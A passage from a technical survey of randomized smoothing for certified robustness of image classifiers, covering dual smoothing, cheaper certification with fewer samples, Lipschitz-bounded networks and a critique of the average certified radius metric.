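An overall σ of 0.5 could thus be split into two steps with σ = 0.71 each. The choice in the second step depends on a noisy view of the image, so the attacker has only limited influence over it. The method targets ℓ∞ attacks. After the first step, it can mask unimportant pixels, and an ℓ∞ change has a smaller ℓ2 norm on the remaining ones, so the second step needs less noise. An ℓ2 attacker could put the whole change into the remaining pixels, so the approach doesn't extend to ℓ2 attacks.

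### Dual Randomized Smoothing

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, published in 2026, Sun, Mao and Vechev treat the choice of σ as a classification problem of its own and certify it by smoothing. A network called the variance estimator assigns each image to one of a few noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Certifying an image x takes three steps:

1. Run CERTIFY on the estimator, with a fixed noise level at least as large as the largest candidate. It returns a noise level σ_c and a radius R_σ within which the estimator keeps choosing σ_c.
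2. Run CERTIFY on the classifier with noise σ_c. It returns a class and a radius R_c.
3. Return the class with the smaller of the two radii.

For any change shorter than R_σ, the classifier still uses σ_c, so Theorem 1 applies as it does with one global noise level. Each run of CERTIFY uses a failure probability of α/2, so both statements hold together with probability at least 1 − α, even if the two runs share noise samples. Using α/2 instead of α hardly affects the radius, which fell from 2.290 to 2.288 in one example with σ = 1.00 and a share of 99%.

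Suppose the estimator chooses σ = 0.5 with 97% of its votes under noise of 1.0, and the classifier then gives the top class 98% of its votes. R_σ is 1.88 and R_c is 1.03, so the certified radius is the smaller value, 1.03. If only 70% of the estimator's votes were for σ = 0.5, R_σ and the certified radius would both be 0.52, about half of R_c.

To train the estimator, Sun, Mao and Vechev compute the certified radius of each training image at every candidate level, using only 100 noisy copies. The target for each level is proportional to e raised to its radius, so the loss depends on how much radius a wrong choice would lose. If the three radii are 0, 1.6 and 0, the middle level gets a target of 71%. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it gets only 36%, because the choice hardly affects the radius. Consistency regularisation makes the estimator's votes more decisive. Finally, they fine-tune the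 classifier on images with noise at the levels the estimator chose.

The following certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 use 10,000 noisy copies per image and the same diffusion denoiser and vision transformer as a starting point. The cascade is Jeong and Shin's method, which picks the largest noise level that certifies the image:

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
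| σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.50 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| σ = 1.00 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| Dual, original classifier | 68.3% | 41.3% | 19.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 76.5% | 39.2% | 21.3% | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 70.5% | 45.3% | 24.7% | 12.5% | 6.7% |

The reported improvements of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 are relative gains over the cascade, equal to three to six percentage points. At every radius, at least one fixed σ does better than the dual system with the original classifier. After fine-tuning, the dual system still does worse than σ = 0.50 up to radius 1.25, although the fixed-noise classifiers were not fine-tuned. It does better only from radius 1.5, close to the largest radius (1.60) that 10,000 samples can certify at σ = 0.50.

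A perfect estimator with a large enough R_σ would match or beat every fixed noise level at every radius, so these gaps come from the estimator's wrong choices and its own limited radius. Adding a fourth candidate level, 0.75, lowered certified accuracy at every radius, presumably because a finer choice is harder to make and to certify. With only 0.25 and 0.5 as candidates, the original classifier reached 78.4% on unaltered images and 48.4% at radius 0.5. Compared with a fixed σ of 0.50, accuracy was five points higher on unaltered images, one point lower at radius 0.5 and three points lower at radius 1.0.

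On ImageNet, with candidate levels of 0.5 and 1.0, the pattern is similar:

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.50 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.00 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The dual system beats the cascade at radii from 0.5 to 1.5 but falls eight points behind it at radius 2.0.

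Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing and an average of 20.2 for the cascade. The estimator accounts for the 60% increase over ordinary smoothing. Training took about 20 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, just computing the best noise level for every training image took 42 hours on 128 cards. Much of this computation may be avoidable, because on CIFAR-10 *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports almost no drop in performance when the estimator trains on a fifth of the images.

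### Certified accuracy in 2026

The dual system is one classifier that has to serve all radii. Developers who care about one particular radius can still do better with older networks chosen for it. The next table sets the fine-tuned dual system beside the highest earlier scores from Carlini and colleagues' comparison and from SmoothAdv with unlabelled images:

| Radius | CIFAR-10, dual | CIFAR-10, earlier | ImageNet, dual | ImageNet, earlier |
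|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45.3% | 65.5% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 24.7% | 40% | 48.0% | 54.3% |
| 1.5 | 12.5% | 29% | 33.6% | 39.8% |
| 2.0 | 6.7% | 19% | 17.0% | 30.4% |

The earlier scores at different radii come from different networks and noise levels, and some used more noisy copies per image. Test conditions also affect the scores. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, a denoiser and classifier of the same types and sizes scored 63.0% in Carlini and colleagues' paper and 57.0% in the 2026 comparison. But such differences are too small to explain the gap at large radii. At radius 1.5, a network trained with SmoothAdv in 2019 certifies more than twice as many CIFAR-10 images as the dual system.

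The dual method can use such specialised networks because its proof doesn't require the same classifier at every noise level. The estimator then routes each image to the network suited to it. Sun, Mao and Vechev tried this on CIFAR-10 with one network for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1.00. Replacing both with stronger networks improved the combined system, and only the estimator needed retraining.

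## 2022 to 2026: certifying with fewer samples

CERTIFY usually takes 100,000 runs of the network per image. Some later methods use fewer runs but keep the guarantee for each image. Others predict the network's votes instead of counting them, which changes or removes the guarantee.

### Votes needed for one radius

Often it is enough to know whether one chosen radius r holds, for instance the size of the largest attack a developer expects. By Theorem 1 it holds if p_A is at least Φ(r/σ), which is 84.1% for r = σ. If all n votes agree, the Clopper-Pearson bound is α^(1/n), so the smallest sufficient n is

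n = ln α / ln Φ(r/σ), rounded up

For α = 0.001 and r = σ, this is 6.908/0.1728 = 39.99, so 40 agreeing votes are enough. The number rises steeply with the radius:

| Radius | Agreeing votes needed, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 19 |
| σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 301 |
| 3σ | 5,114 |
| 3.81σ | about 100,000 |

Requiring every vote to agree is a strict test. If f returns the top class on 99% of an image's noisy copies, the true radius is 2.33σ, but 40 votes all agree only 67% of the time. With 100 votes, only 95 need to agree to certify σ, and the same image passes 99.9% of the time.

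Images close to the threshold need the most votes. With p_A = 85%, for example, the true radius is 1.04σ, and about 17,000 votes give an even chance of certifying a radius of σ.

### Choosing the sample size for each image

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, choose the number of votes separately for each image. They use a small pilot sample to estimate the vote share roughly, then calculate how much the certified radius would shrink with a smaller main sample. The loss is often very small. The ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound is valid if the main sample reuses no pilot votes and its size is fixed before it is drawn.

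The savings depend on how much radius one is willing to lose. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind on CIFAR-10 with a maximum of 10,000 votes and a strict limit on the loss of radius. It used 5,883 votes per image on average.

### Stopping early without breaking the guarantee

Checking an ordinary confidence bound as the votes come in, and stopping once it is high enough, makes false certificates more likely. Suppose f returns blue or red with probability 1/2 each, so that no radius is justified, and the developer checks after every vote whether the bound for blue exceeds one half at α = 0.001. Each check is another chance to certify blue wrongly, so the overall probability of a false certificate can exceed 0.001.

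Ten blue votes out of ten pass the check, and the probability of this is 1/1,024, or 0.00098, which is nearly all of α. But 13 blue votes out of 14 also pass, and the sequences that first pass at that point add 0.00061. More sequences can pass at 16 out of 18 and 18 out of 21. After 21 votes, the total probability of a false certificate is 0.0022, more than twice α. Each check on its own has an error probability below α, but the developer gets a false certificate if any one of them fails. With no limit on the number of votes, a false certificate is certain eventually.

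Horváth and colleagues, whose ensembles need more computation per vote, avoid the problem by dividing α among a few planned stages. Each stage draws a larger fresh sample and tests the same target radius. For example, with three stages, each may err with probability 0.00033, which keeps the total error probability below 0.001. If the first stage has 100 votes and the target is σ, 96 agreeing votes are enough to certify it. The image with a 99% share passes at this stage 99.7% of the time.

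The procedure can also stop early without certifying if an upper bound on p_A falls below the threshold. Stopping by mistake loses a certificate but can't produce a false one. The test only checks whether one given radius can be certified, so it can't supply the individual radii needed to compute an average certified radius.

In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) removes the fixed stages by using confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously with probability 1 − α. The procedure can therefore check the bounds after every vote and stop at any time.

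One way to build such a sequence is through betting. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each vote, at odds that would be fair if p_A were exactly 84.1%. A simple strategy multiplies the money by 0.99/0.841 = 1.18 after a vote for the top class and by 0.01/0.159 = 0.063 after any other vote. If p_A is 84.1% or less, the gambler can't expect to gain, so by Ville's inequality the probability of ever reaching $1,000 is at most 1/1,000. Reaching $1,000 therefore certifies the radius σ at α = 0.001.

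With this strategy, 43 agreeing votes are enough, compared with 40 when the sample size is fixed in advance. One dissenting vote raises these numbers to 61 and 54. For the image with a 99% share, the test stops after about 52 votes on average. Running the same game against every candidate value of p_A gives a lower bound, and therefore a radius, that is valid at every point during sampling.

Voráček also tightens the Clopper-Pearson bound. Vote counts are whole numbers, so the bound's actual error probability is usually below α. For example, it is 0.00076 for the rule of 95 votes in 100. Randomizing the bound raises this probability to exactly α, which allows the bound to be tighter.

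Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, provide an independent timing of the confidence sequences, on networks trained with noise and with σ = 0.5:

| Dataset | Procedure | Seconds per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 votes | 9.8 | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence sequence | 1.2 | 40.9% | 22.0% |
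| ImageNet | 100,000 votes | 123.5 | 45.4% | 34.6% |
| ImageNet | Confidence sequence | 24.9 | 45.6% | 34.2% |

Certification was eight times faster on CIFAR-10 and five times faster on ImageNet, with almost the same certified accuracy.

Not every method with early stopping has this protection. Park and colleagues also tested a rule, inspired by Voráček's work, that checks after each tenth of the maximum number of samples and stops when more votes seem unlikely to increase the radius much. Because it then reports an ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound, the guarantee at level α no longer follows. The resulting error may be small, since the rule doesn't keep sampling until the bound is favourable.

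### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Lin and colleagues replace the noisy runs with a calculation based on one run of the network:

1. Run the network on the unaltered image and compute how its last hidden layer responds to small changes in each pixel.
2. Assume that this response stays linear under the noise. The class scores then approximately follow a Gaussian distribution, whose mean and covariance one can calculate. The covariance also includes uncertainty about the weights of the last layer.
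3. Convert this into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. The conversion formula is called the Laplace bridge.
4. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the top class has the highest probability. Use this count in the Clopper-Pearson bound and the usual radius formula.

Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution takes far less time than running a network. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, the time per CIFAR-10 image with the SqueezeNet network fell from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds, a 494-fold speedup. On a data-centre graphics card, the speedup was 14-fold on CIFAR-10 and 11-fold on ImageNet.

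The theorem behind step 3 assumes that the covariance of the scores is small and that the distributions involved are smooth. Then the KL divergence between the Gaussian-based distribution and the Dirichlet distribution is at most a constant times the size of the covariance, plus smaller terms. Lin and colleagues don't calculate the constant, and the algorithm doesn't lower p_A to allow for the error. Even with a KL divergence of 0.02, the top-class probability could be 96.5% when the Dirichlet distribution gives 99%, which would cut the radius from 2.33σ to 1.81σ.

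The proof also chooses Dirichlet parameters to match both the mean and the covariance, which is impossible in general because the distribution has too few parameters. The algorithm uses a different formula.

The assumption in step 2 is a bigger problem, because no result bounds its error. Lin and colleagues justify the linear approximation for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28. The Clopper-Pearson bound in step 4 covers only the randomness in sampling from the Dirichlet distribution. The reported radius therefore has no guaranteed relation to the true vote share, either for each image or on average.

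The experiments suggest that the error is very large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, Lin and colleagues report these certified accuracies at σ = 0.5:

| Procedure | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 votes | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

Lin and colleagues present the second row as stronger robustness, but 100,000 votes give an almost exact estimate of the vote share, and the correct class had a clear majority on only 8.4% of the images. If both rows describe the same network, the analytic lower bound on p_A must be false for about three quarters of the test set. The radii can't plausibly describe the base classifier either, since an attack in Cao and Gong's experiments fooled an unprotected CIFAR-10 network with changes of average length 0.11.

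Training with noise raises the sampled accuracy at radius 0 from 8.4% to 63.4%, but Lin and colleagues found that it slightly lowers their method's scores. They attribute the drop to a poorer approximation, but it would also be expected if the method mostly measures confidence on clean images. Their method is faster than sampling, but it produces an estimate with no proven error limit rather than a certificate.

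### RRISE

Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict vote shares from the unaltered image. They first run the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and store the vote shares. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and they train only its last part to match the stored shares. One run of the trained surrogate then gives a predicted class and a predicted top-class probability q.

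Since q may be too high, they calibrate it on M held-out images. For each one, they sample votes for the surrogate's predicted class, compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound, and subtract it from q. They then choose an offset u that is at least as large as most of these differences. For a new image, the radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(q − u)

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, M was 1,000 and u was the 752nd smallest difference, so the method allows u to be too small for about a quarter of images.

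This is an example of conformal calibration. If new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, then p_A is at least q − u with probability at least 1 − β − γ, where β is the failure probability of the Clopper-Pearson bounds and γ is the share of images for which u may be too small. This probability is an average over images, so the surrogate can be wrong about a particular image every time, whereas CERTIFY's failure probability applies to each image separately.

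The average also includes images that get no certificate. If the theorem allows a quarter of all radii to be too large and the surrogate certifies half of the images, up to half of its certificates could be false.

With β + γ = 0.25, the certified accuracies at radius 0 were:

| Dataset | 10,000 votes | RRISE |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.63% | 87.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.88% | 70.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.75% | 33.91% |
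| Tiny ImageNet | 27.98% | 27.43% |

The largest gap is 0.84 percentage points. Park and colleagues used a failure probability of 0.25, instead of the usual 0.001, for both the surrogate and the sampled certificates, but this helps the surrogate more. With 10,000 votes, returning to 0.001 would raise the vote share needed for a sampled certificate only from about 50.3% to 51.5%, while the surrogate's offset would have to cover nearly the worst error among thousands of calibration images.

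Radius 0 is also the easiest test, because it only requires a majority. The same offset applies to every image, so it reduces the radius most where the vote is nearly unanimous. An offset of 0.05 would limit every radius to 1.64σ, while 10,000 agreeing votes without the offset certify 3.20σ at α = 0.001.

The theorem also doesn't cover the surrogate's output on altered images, because they don't come from the calibration distribution. The theorem shows that g assigns the same class throughout a ball around an unaltered image. In use, the surrogate replaces g, and an attacker can search for an altered image that the two classify differently. The user would have to run PREDICT to get the protection of g.

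The savings equal the initial computation after about 50,000 certified images on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on Tiny ImageNet. These are the sizes of the training sets, because preparing each training image takes 10,000 runs and each later query saves about 10,000.

Park and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, RRISE breaks even with the two methods that vary the sample size after about 210,000 and 180,000 queries. Their own compute formula and average sample sizes imply only about 90,000 and 73,000. But if a developer needs to certify just one modest radius and a staged test takes 100 votes per image, RRISE would need about five million queries to break even.

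### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues also accept a guarantee that holds on average, but theirs covers altered inputs. They replace the certificate with a cheap rule, such as approving an image if the network's confidence is above a threshold. A false approval occurs when an attack has changed the prediction and the rule still approves the altered image. They set the threshold so that

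P(prediction changed and image approved) ≤ t

for any attack of length up to r, where t is a rate that the developer chooses. The method assumes that the original images come from the same distribution as a calibration set, which needs no labels. The attacker may know the network and the image but not the fresh noise that the system will draw.

Calibration uses the limit on how fast a smoothed score can change. In the version with one noisy copy per calibration image, the error rate on unaltered images must be at most

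Φ(Φ⁻¹(t) − r/σ)

so that no attack can raise it above t. For t = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7%. For r = 1.0 it is 0.013%, and because the calibration formula adds one error as a safety margin, it would need about 7,500 images even if the rule never made a mistake. Small radii therefore suit this version much better.

On ImageNet, with the first of these settings, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 noisy copies certified 70.1% of images, counting correct and incorrect predictions. The single-run rule approved 56.1%, with a reported error of 2.29%. Approving an image took one run, but finding its majority class took another 50, so the whole procedure was 39 times faster than ordinary smoothing rather than 1,950 times.

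A developer can also use sampling whenever the faster rule rejects an image. This raised the share of approved images to 72.4% but reduced the speedup to 2.4 times. The guarantee still holds only on average, because the faster rule's approvals can be false.

The average applies to the original images as the system normally receives them, so false approvals can be more common for some classes or types of image than for others. An attacker who can choose which images to alter could concentrate on those. CERTIFY doesn't have this weakness, because its guarantee holds for any input.

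### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Another way to certify in a single run is to build a network whose output can't change quickly as its input changes. If the Lipschitz constant of the gap between the top score and another class's score is at most K, the prediction can't switch to that class until the input has moved by at least the gap divided by K. The smallest such distance over all other classes is the certified radius. Apart from rounding errors, this guarantee is deterministic for every input, and it requires no noise.

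Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network, but for ordinary networks this bound is far too large to be useful. Orthogonal matrices solve this problem because they preserve Euclidean length, so a stack of them has a constant of exactly 1. Keeping large matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, which had kept most of these networks small.

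In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) update the matrices directly within the set of orthogonal matrices, using a short approximation that works because each training step is small. They also replace convolutions with shifts, which move some of the network's internal values to neighbouring positions. They prove that shifts, with or without a change of sign, are the only single-channel convolutions with wrap-around edges that preserve length. Their networks, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, have up to two billion parameters.

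The next table compares LipNeXt with smoothed models on ImageNet. The smaller radius is 36/255, or about 0.14. The smoothed models' scores at radius 0.5 are lower limits on their scores at that radius, because certified accuracy can only rise as the radius shrinks.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Radius 0.14 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | ImageNet | 41.2% | 22.4% |
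| ResNet-50, Gaussian training (2019) | 26 million | ImageNet | at least 49% | 37% |
| Diffusion model and BEiT (2022) | 857 million | ImageNet and more | at least 71.1% | 54.3% |

LipNeXt used a separately trained network for each radius, and the smoothed models used the best noise level for each radius. The 2019 ResNet-50 certifies more images than LipNeXt at both radii with a small fraction of the parameters and no extra data, so neither model size nor data explains why LipNeXt certifies fewer.

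The comparison on CIFAR-10 is closer. The smoothed scores are again lower limits, taken from the next larger published radius:

| Model | Parameters | Extra data | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 256 million | None | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Generated images | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| SmoothAdv, ResNet-110 (2019) | 1.7 million | None | at least 73% | at least 58% | at least 58% |
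| Diffusion model and fine-tuned Wide-ResNet (2022) | 86 million | None | at least 76.7% | at least 63.8% | at least 63.8% |

Without extra data, LipNeXt is behind the diffusion-based model at all three radii. With generated training images, LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of unaltered images correctly and may be ahead at the two smaller radii, but the lower limits aren't enough to tell. Smoothing is clearly ahead at the largest radius, 0.42.

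Lowering α from 0.001 to 0.000001 only doubles the number of agreeing votes needed to certify the radius σ, from 40 to 80. Hu and colleagues therefore overstate how many more samples a lower false-certificate rate takes. They also argue that a rate of even 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. An application that needs absolute certainty would still require a deterministic method.

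The difference in computation is also smaller than the difference in the number of runs. One run of the larger ImageNet LipNeXt uses nearly 80 times as many parameters as one run of ResNet-50, and certifying a modest radius may take only 40 to 100 runs of ResNet-50. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised its certified accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.9 points at radius 0.14 and 1.3 points at radius 1.0.

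## 2024 to 2026: whether the average certified radius measures robustness

The certified accuracy of a smoothed classifier varies with the radius, and the curves of two classifiers often cross. Many researchers therefore rank training methods by a single number, the average certified radius (ACR). In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Sun and colleagues argue that the field should stop using ACR.

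They surveyed 13 papers from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024, all of which use CERTIFY and propose methods for general use. Ten of the papers change the base classifier and claim the best results to date. Seven of those base the claim on ACR and do not show higher certified accuracy at every radius. Requiring higher accuracy at every radius is strict, since a method fails if it is half a percentage point worse at a single radius. Still, the ranking of most of these methods depends on which radius one cares about.

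### A classifier that ignores its input

Suppose f returns "cat" for every image. The vote is always unanimous, so CERTIFY returns the largest radius it can prove, which is 3.81σ with 100,000 samples. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are equally common, so f is right on 10% of the images, and its ACR is 0.1 × 3.81σ = 0.381σ.

At σ = 1, the constant classifier's ACR is 0.381, well below the 0.534 of Gaussian training. At σ = 2.1, it is about 0.80, just above 0.799, the highest ACR in the earlier version of Jeong and Shin's 2020 paper on consistency regularisation. A classifier that has learned nothing about images can therefore match a carefully trained one, but only if σ can be chosen freely. Researchers normally compare networks at the same σ, and at the usual levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 the constant classifier has the lowest ACR.

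Sun and colleagues keep σ fixed and raise the number of samples n instead. They prove that a constant classifier can reach any ACR if n is large enough, because the largest certifiable radius grows without limit as n increases. This matters little in practice, since CERTIFY would need about 10¹⁶ votes per image for a constant classifier to reach an ACR of 0.80 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.

Their numerical example is more useful. It has two equally common classes, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier is constant, and the other gives the correct class 90% of the votes on every image. The first three rows are theirs, and the last follows from the same formulas:

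| Samples n | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, 90% of votes on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The ranking of the two classifiers by average certified radius changes twice between 50 and 200 samples, although the classifiers themselves stay the same. With the usual 100,000 samples, the constant classifier scores far higher, even though it is wrong on half of the images and the other classifier is right on all of them.

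Certified accuracy has a similar flaw at large radii. On CIFAR-10, a constant classifier with σ = 1 has 10% certified accuracy at every radius up to 3.81. At radius 2.0, Gaussian training achieves only 6.0%, and the fine-tuned system of *Dual Randomized Smoothing* achieves 6.7%. A certified accuracy below 10% on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of useful robustness.

### The weight of easy inputs

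The stronger objection holds at a fixed σ and a fixed n. The certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), rises more and more steeply as p_A approaches 1:

| p_A | Radius | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 5.7σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 37.5σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 297σ |

Near the highest p_A that 100,000 samples can certify, the slope of the radius with respect to p_A is over 3,500σ. An image adds nothing to the ACR until its correct class has more than half of the votes. Raising p_A from 99% to 99.9% on an easy image adds 0.76σ to its radius. To add as much with a misclassified image, training would have to raise its correct class to 78% of the votes.

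The slope alone doesn't show that ACR is a bad measure of robustness. Raising p_A from 99% to 99.9% removes nine tenths of the remaining errors, which may be difficult, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that p_A is not necessarily easier to raise on easy images. The 0.76σ this adds to the radius is also extra distance that an attacker has to cover. The disagreement is about whether extra distance on an already safe image can make up for getting another image wrong. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns some people's faces.

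They also checked whether existing training methods favour easy images, meaning those on which the correct class gets more than half of the votes. For CIFAR-10 networks with σ = 0.50, they measured the average size of the gradient that an image contributes to training, separately for easy and hard images. With Gaussian training, the average for easy images was 0.45 times the average for hard ones. The ratio was 0.78 for consistency regularisation, about 1.0 for SmoothAdv and SmoothMix, and 4.28 for CAT-RS.

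All four methods thus give easy images more relative weight than Gaussian training does. The ratio doesn't track the ACR closely, though, since SmoothAdv has a higher ratio than consistency regularisation but a lower ACR. Jeong, Kim and Shin intended CAT-RS to favour easy images.

### Raising the ACR on purpose

If ACR mainly depends on easy images, a developer should be able to raise it by training on them. Sun and colleagues made three changes to Gaussian training on CIFAR-10:

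- After 60 or 70 of the 150 passes over the training set, they discarded every image on which the network classified fewer than 40% or 50% of 100 noisy copies correctly. This left 91% of the images at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.50 and 58% at σ = 1.00.
- Every ten passes, they estimated each remaining image's certified radius from 16 noisy copies and sampled images with larger radii more often. With so few copies, the largest possible weight is only about 1.6 times the smallest.
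- For each noisy copy that the network classified correctly, they changed the noise in three to six small steps to make the network fail, keeping the length of the noise constant. They left a copy alone if the network already misclassified it.

The third change resembles the search in CAT-RS, which limits how far the noise may move. Sun and colleagues limit only the length of the noise vector, because Gaussian noise vectors of equal length have equal probability density. In practice their steps total between 0.75 and 2, so the search stays fairly close to the original noise.

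With all three changes, the ACR was 0.564 at σ = 0.25, 0.760 at σ = 0.50 and 0.844 at σ = 1.00, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS. Over three training runs, the means were 0.561, 0.759 and 0.843, so only the lead at σ = 1.00 is clear. The results at σ = 0.50 show where the gain comes from:

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
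| Discarding and reweighting | 0.672 | 68.5% | 60.1% | 51.0% | 32.4% | 16.7% |
| Noise search only | 0.701 | 63.4% | 56.2% | 49.1% | 34.5% | 22.1% |
| All three changes | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

Compared with Gaussian training, the full method certifies three times as many images at radius 1.5 but misclassifies 40.7% of unaltered images, up from 31.3%. Sun and colleagues attribute the extra errors to neglecting hard inputs.

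Their ablation complicates that reading. Discarding hard images and reweighting the others lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.2 points and raised certified accuracy at every positive radius in the table. The loss appears when the noise search is added, probably because the search gives the network many new errors to correct on images it already recognises. (The table here uses the Gaussian network from the main comparison. The paper's ablation lists a weaker one at this noise level, with an ACR of 0.525.) At σ = 1.00, however, where they discarded 42% of the training images, discarding and reweighting lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 51.5% to 48.8%, and the noise search lowered it further, to 42.0%.

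On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues skipped the reweighting and discarded only images for which a Gaussian-trained network classified fewer than 10% or 20% of the noisy copies correctly. This recovered 85% to 97% of the best method's ACR lead over Gaussian training. These percentages are rough because earlier comparisons of ImageNet networks used only 500 test images and the gaps between the leading methods are small.

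### Reporting the curve instead

Sun and colleagues recommend two replacements for the average certified radius. One is to report the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels, provided everyone certifies with the same n and α. This reflects how a developer would decide which attacks matter and then choose σ. Carlini and colleagues had already reported their diffusion-based results this way.

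When n and α vary, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of vote shares for the correct class, estimated with 100,000 samples. Readers can then estimate the certified accuracy for a smaller sample without running the network. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1.00 with 100 votes and α = 0.01 requires a vote share of at least 81%. Their network reaches that share on 31.6% of the test images, so its certified accuracy would be about 31.6%, compared with 36.5% for 100,000 votes and α = 0.001. This estimate is approximate even if the distribution is exact, because the number of votes an image receives varies by chance. An image with a true share of 81% gets at least 81 votes out of 100 only about half the time, and images with higher or lower shares can also fail or pass by chance.

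At a fixed σ, one network is better than another under every sampling budget if, at each threshold between 50% and 100%, more of its images have a vote share above that threshold. Often neither network meets this condition, and the distribution of vote shares then shows the trade-off between them but not which is better overall.

### The training gains at each radius

The next table applies the first recommendation to the CIFAR-10 results in the critique. Each entry is the best of the three networks with σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00:

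| Training | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 33.7% | 24.0% | 18.4% |
| MACER | 78.7% | 68.3% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 23.8% | 18.6% |
| Consistency | 75.8% | 67.4% | 57.5% | 35.9% | 22.9% | 16.6% |
| SmoothMix | 77.1% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 18.6% |
| CAT-RS | 76.3% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 19.3% |
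| Sun and colleagues' three changes | 76.6% | 69.1% | 59.3% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 20.6% |

The five published methods still beat Gaussian training at radii of 0.5 and above, by 6 to 9 points at radius 0.5 and by 10 to 15 points at radius 1.0. At radius 0.25, the best of them gains less than two points and SmoothAdv loses one point. On unaltered images, all five do 3 to 8 points worse than Gaussian training.

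That last result differs from the earlier papers, in which MACER and SmoothMix seemed to preserve or even improve accuracy on unaltered images at σ = 0.25. Those papers compared them with a Gaussian network that was trained on one noisy copy of each image and reached 76.6%. Sun and colleagues trained the Gaussian network on four copies, as CAT-RS does, and it reached 81.3%. The extra copies also raised its ACR at σ = 0.25 from 0.424 to 0.486, which accounts for part of the published gain in ACR.

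Among the specialised methods, the evidence for a real advance is strongest for CAT-RS, which beats SmoothMix at every positive radius in the table. On ImageNet at σ = 1.00, CAT-RS matches Gaussian training on unaltered images and certifies more images at radius 1.0 (35.2% against 32.6%) and radius 2.0 (26.8% against 19.4%). SmoothMix improves on consistency regularisation mainly at radii of 1.0 and above. MACER does best at the small radii, where the differences between the specialised methods matter least for robustness.

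Progress since SmoothAdv is harder to establish. The table includes only a few SmoothAdv settings, and the best networks from the full 2019 SmoothAdv search scored higher than CAT-RS at radii 0.25 and 1.5 and within about one point at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. Choosing the best of hundreds of networks at each radius favours SmoothAdv, but the later methods' higher ACR still doesn't come with a clear lead at each radius.

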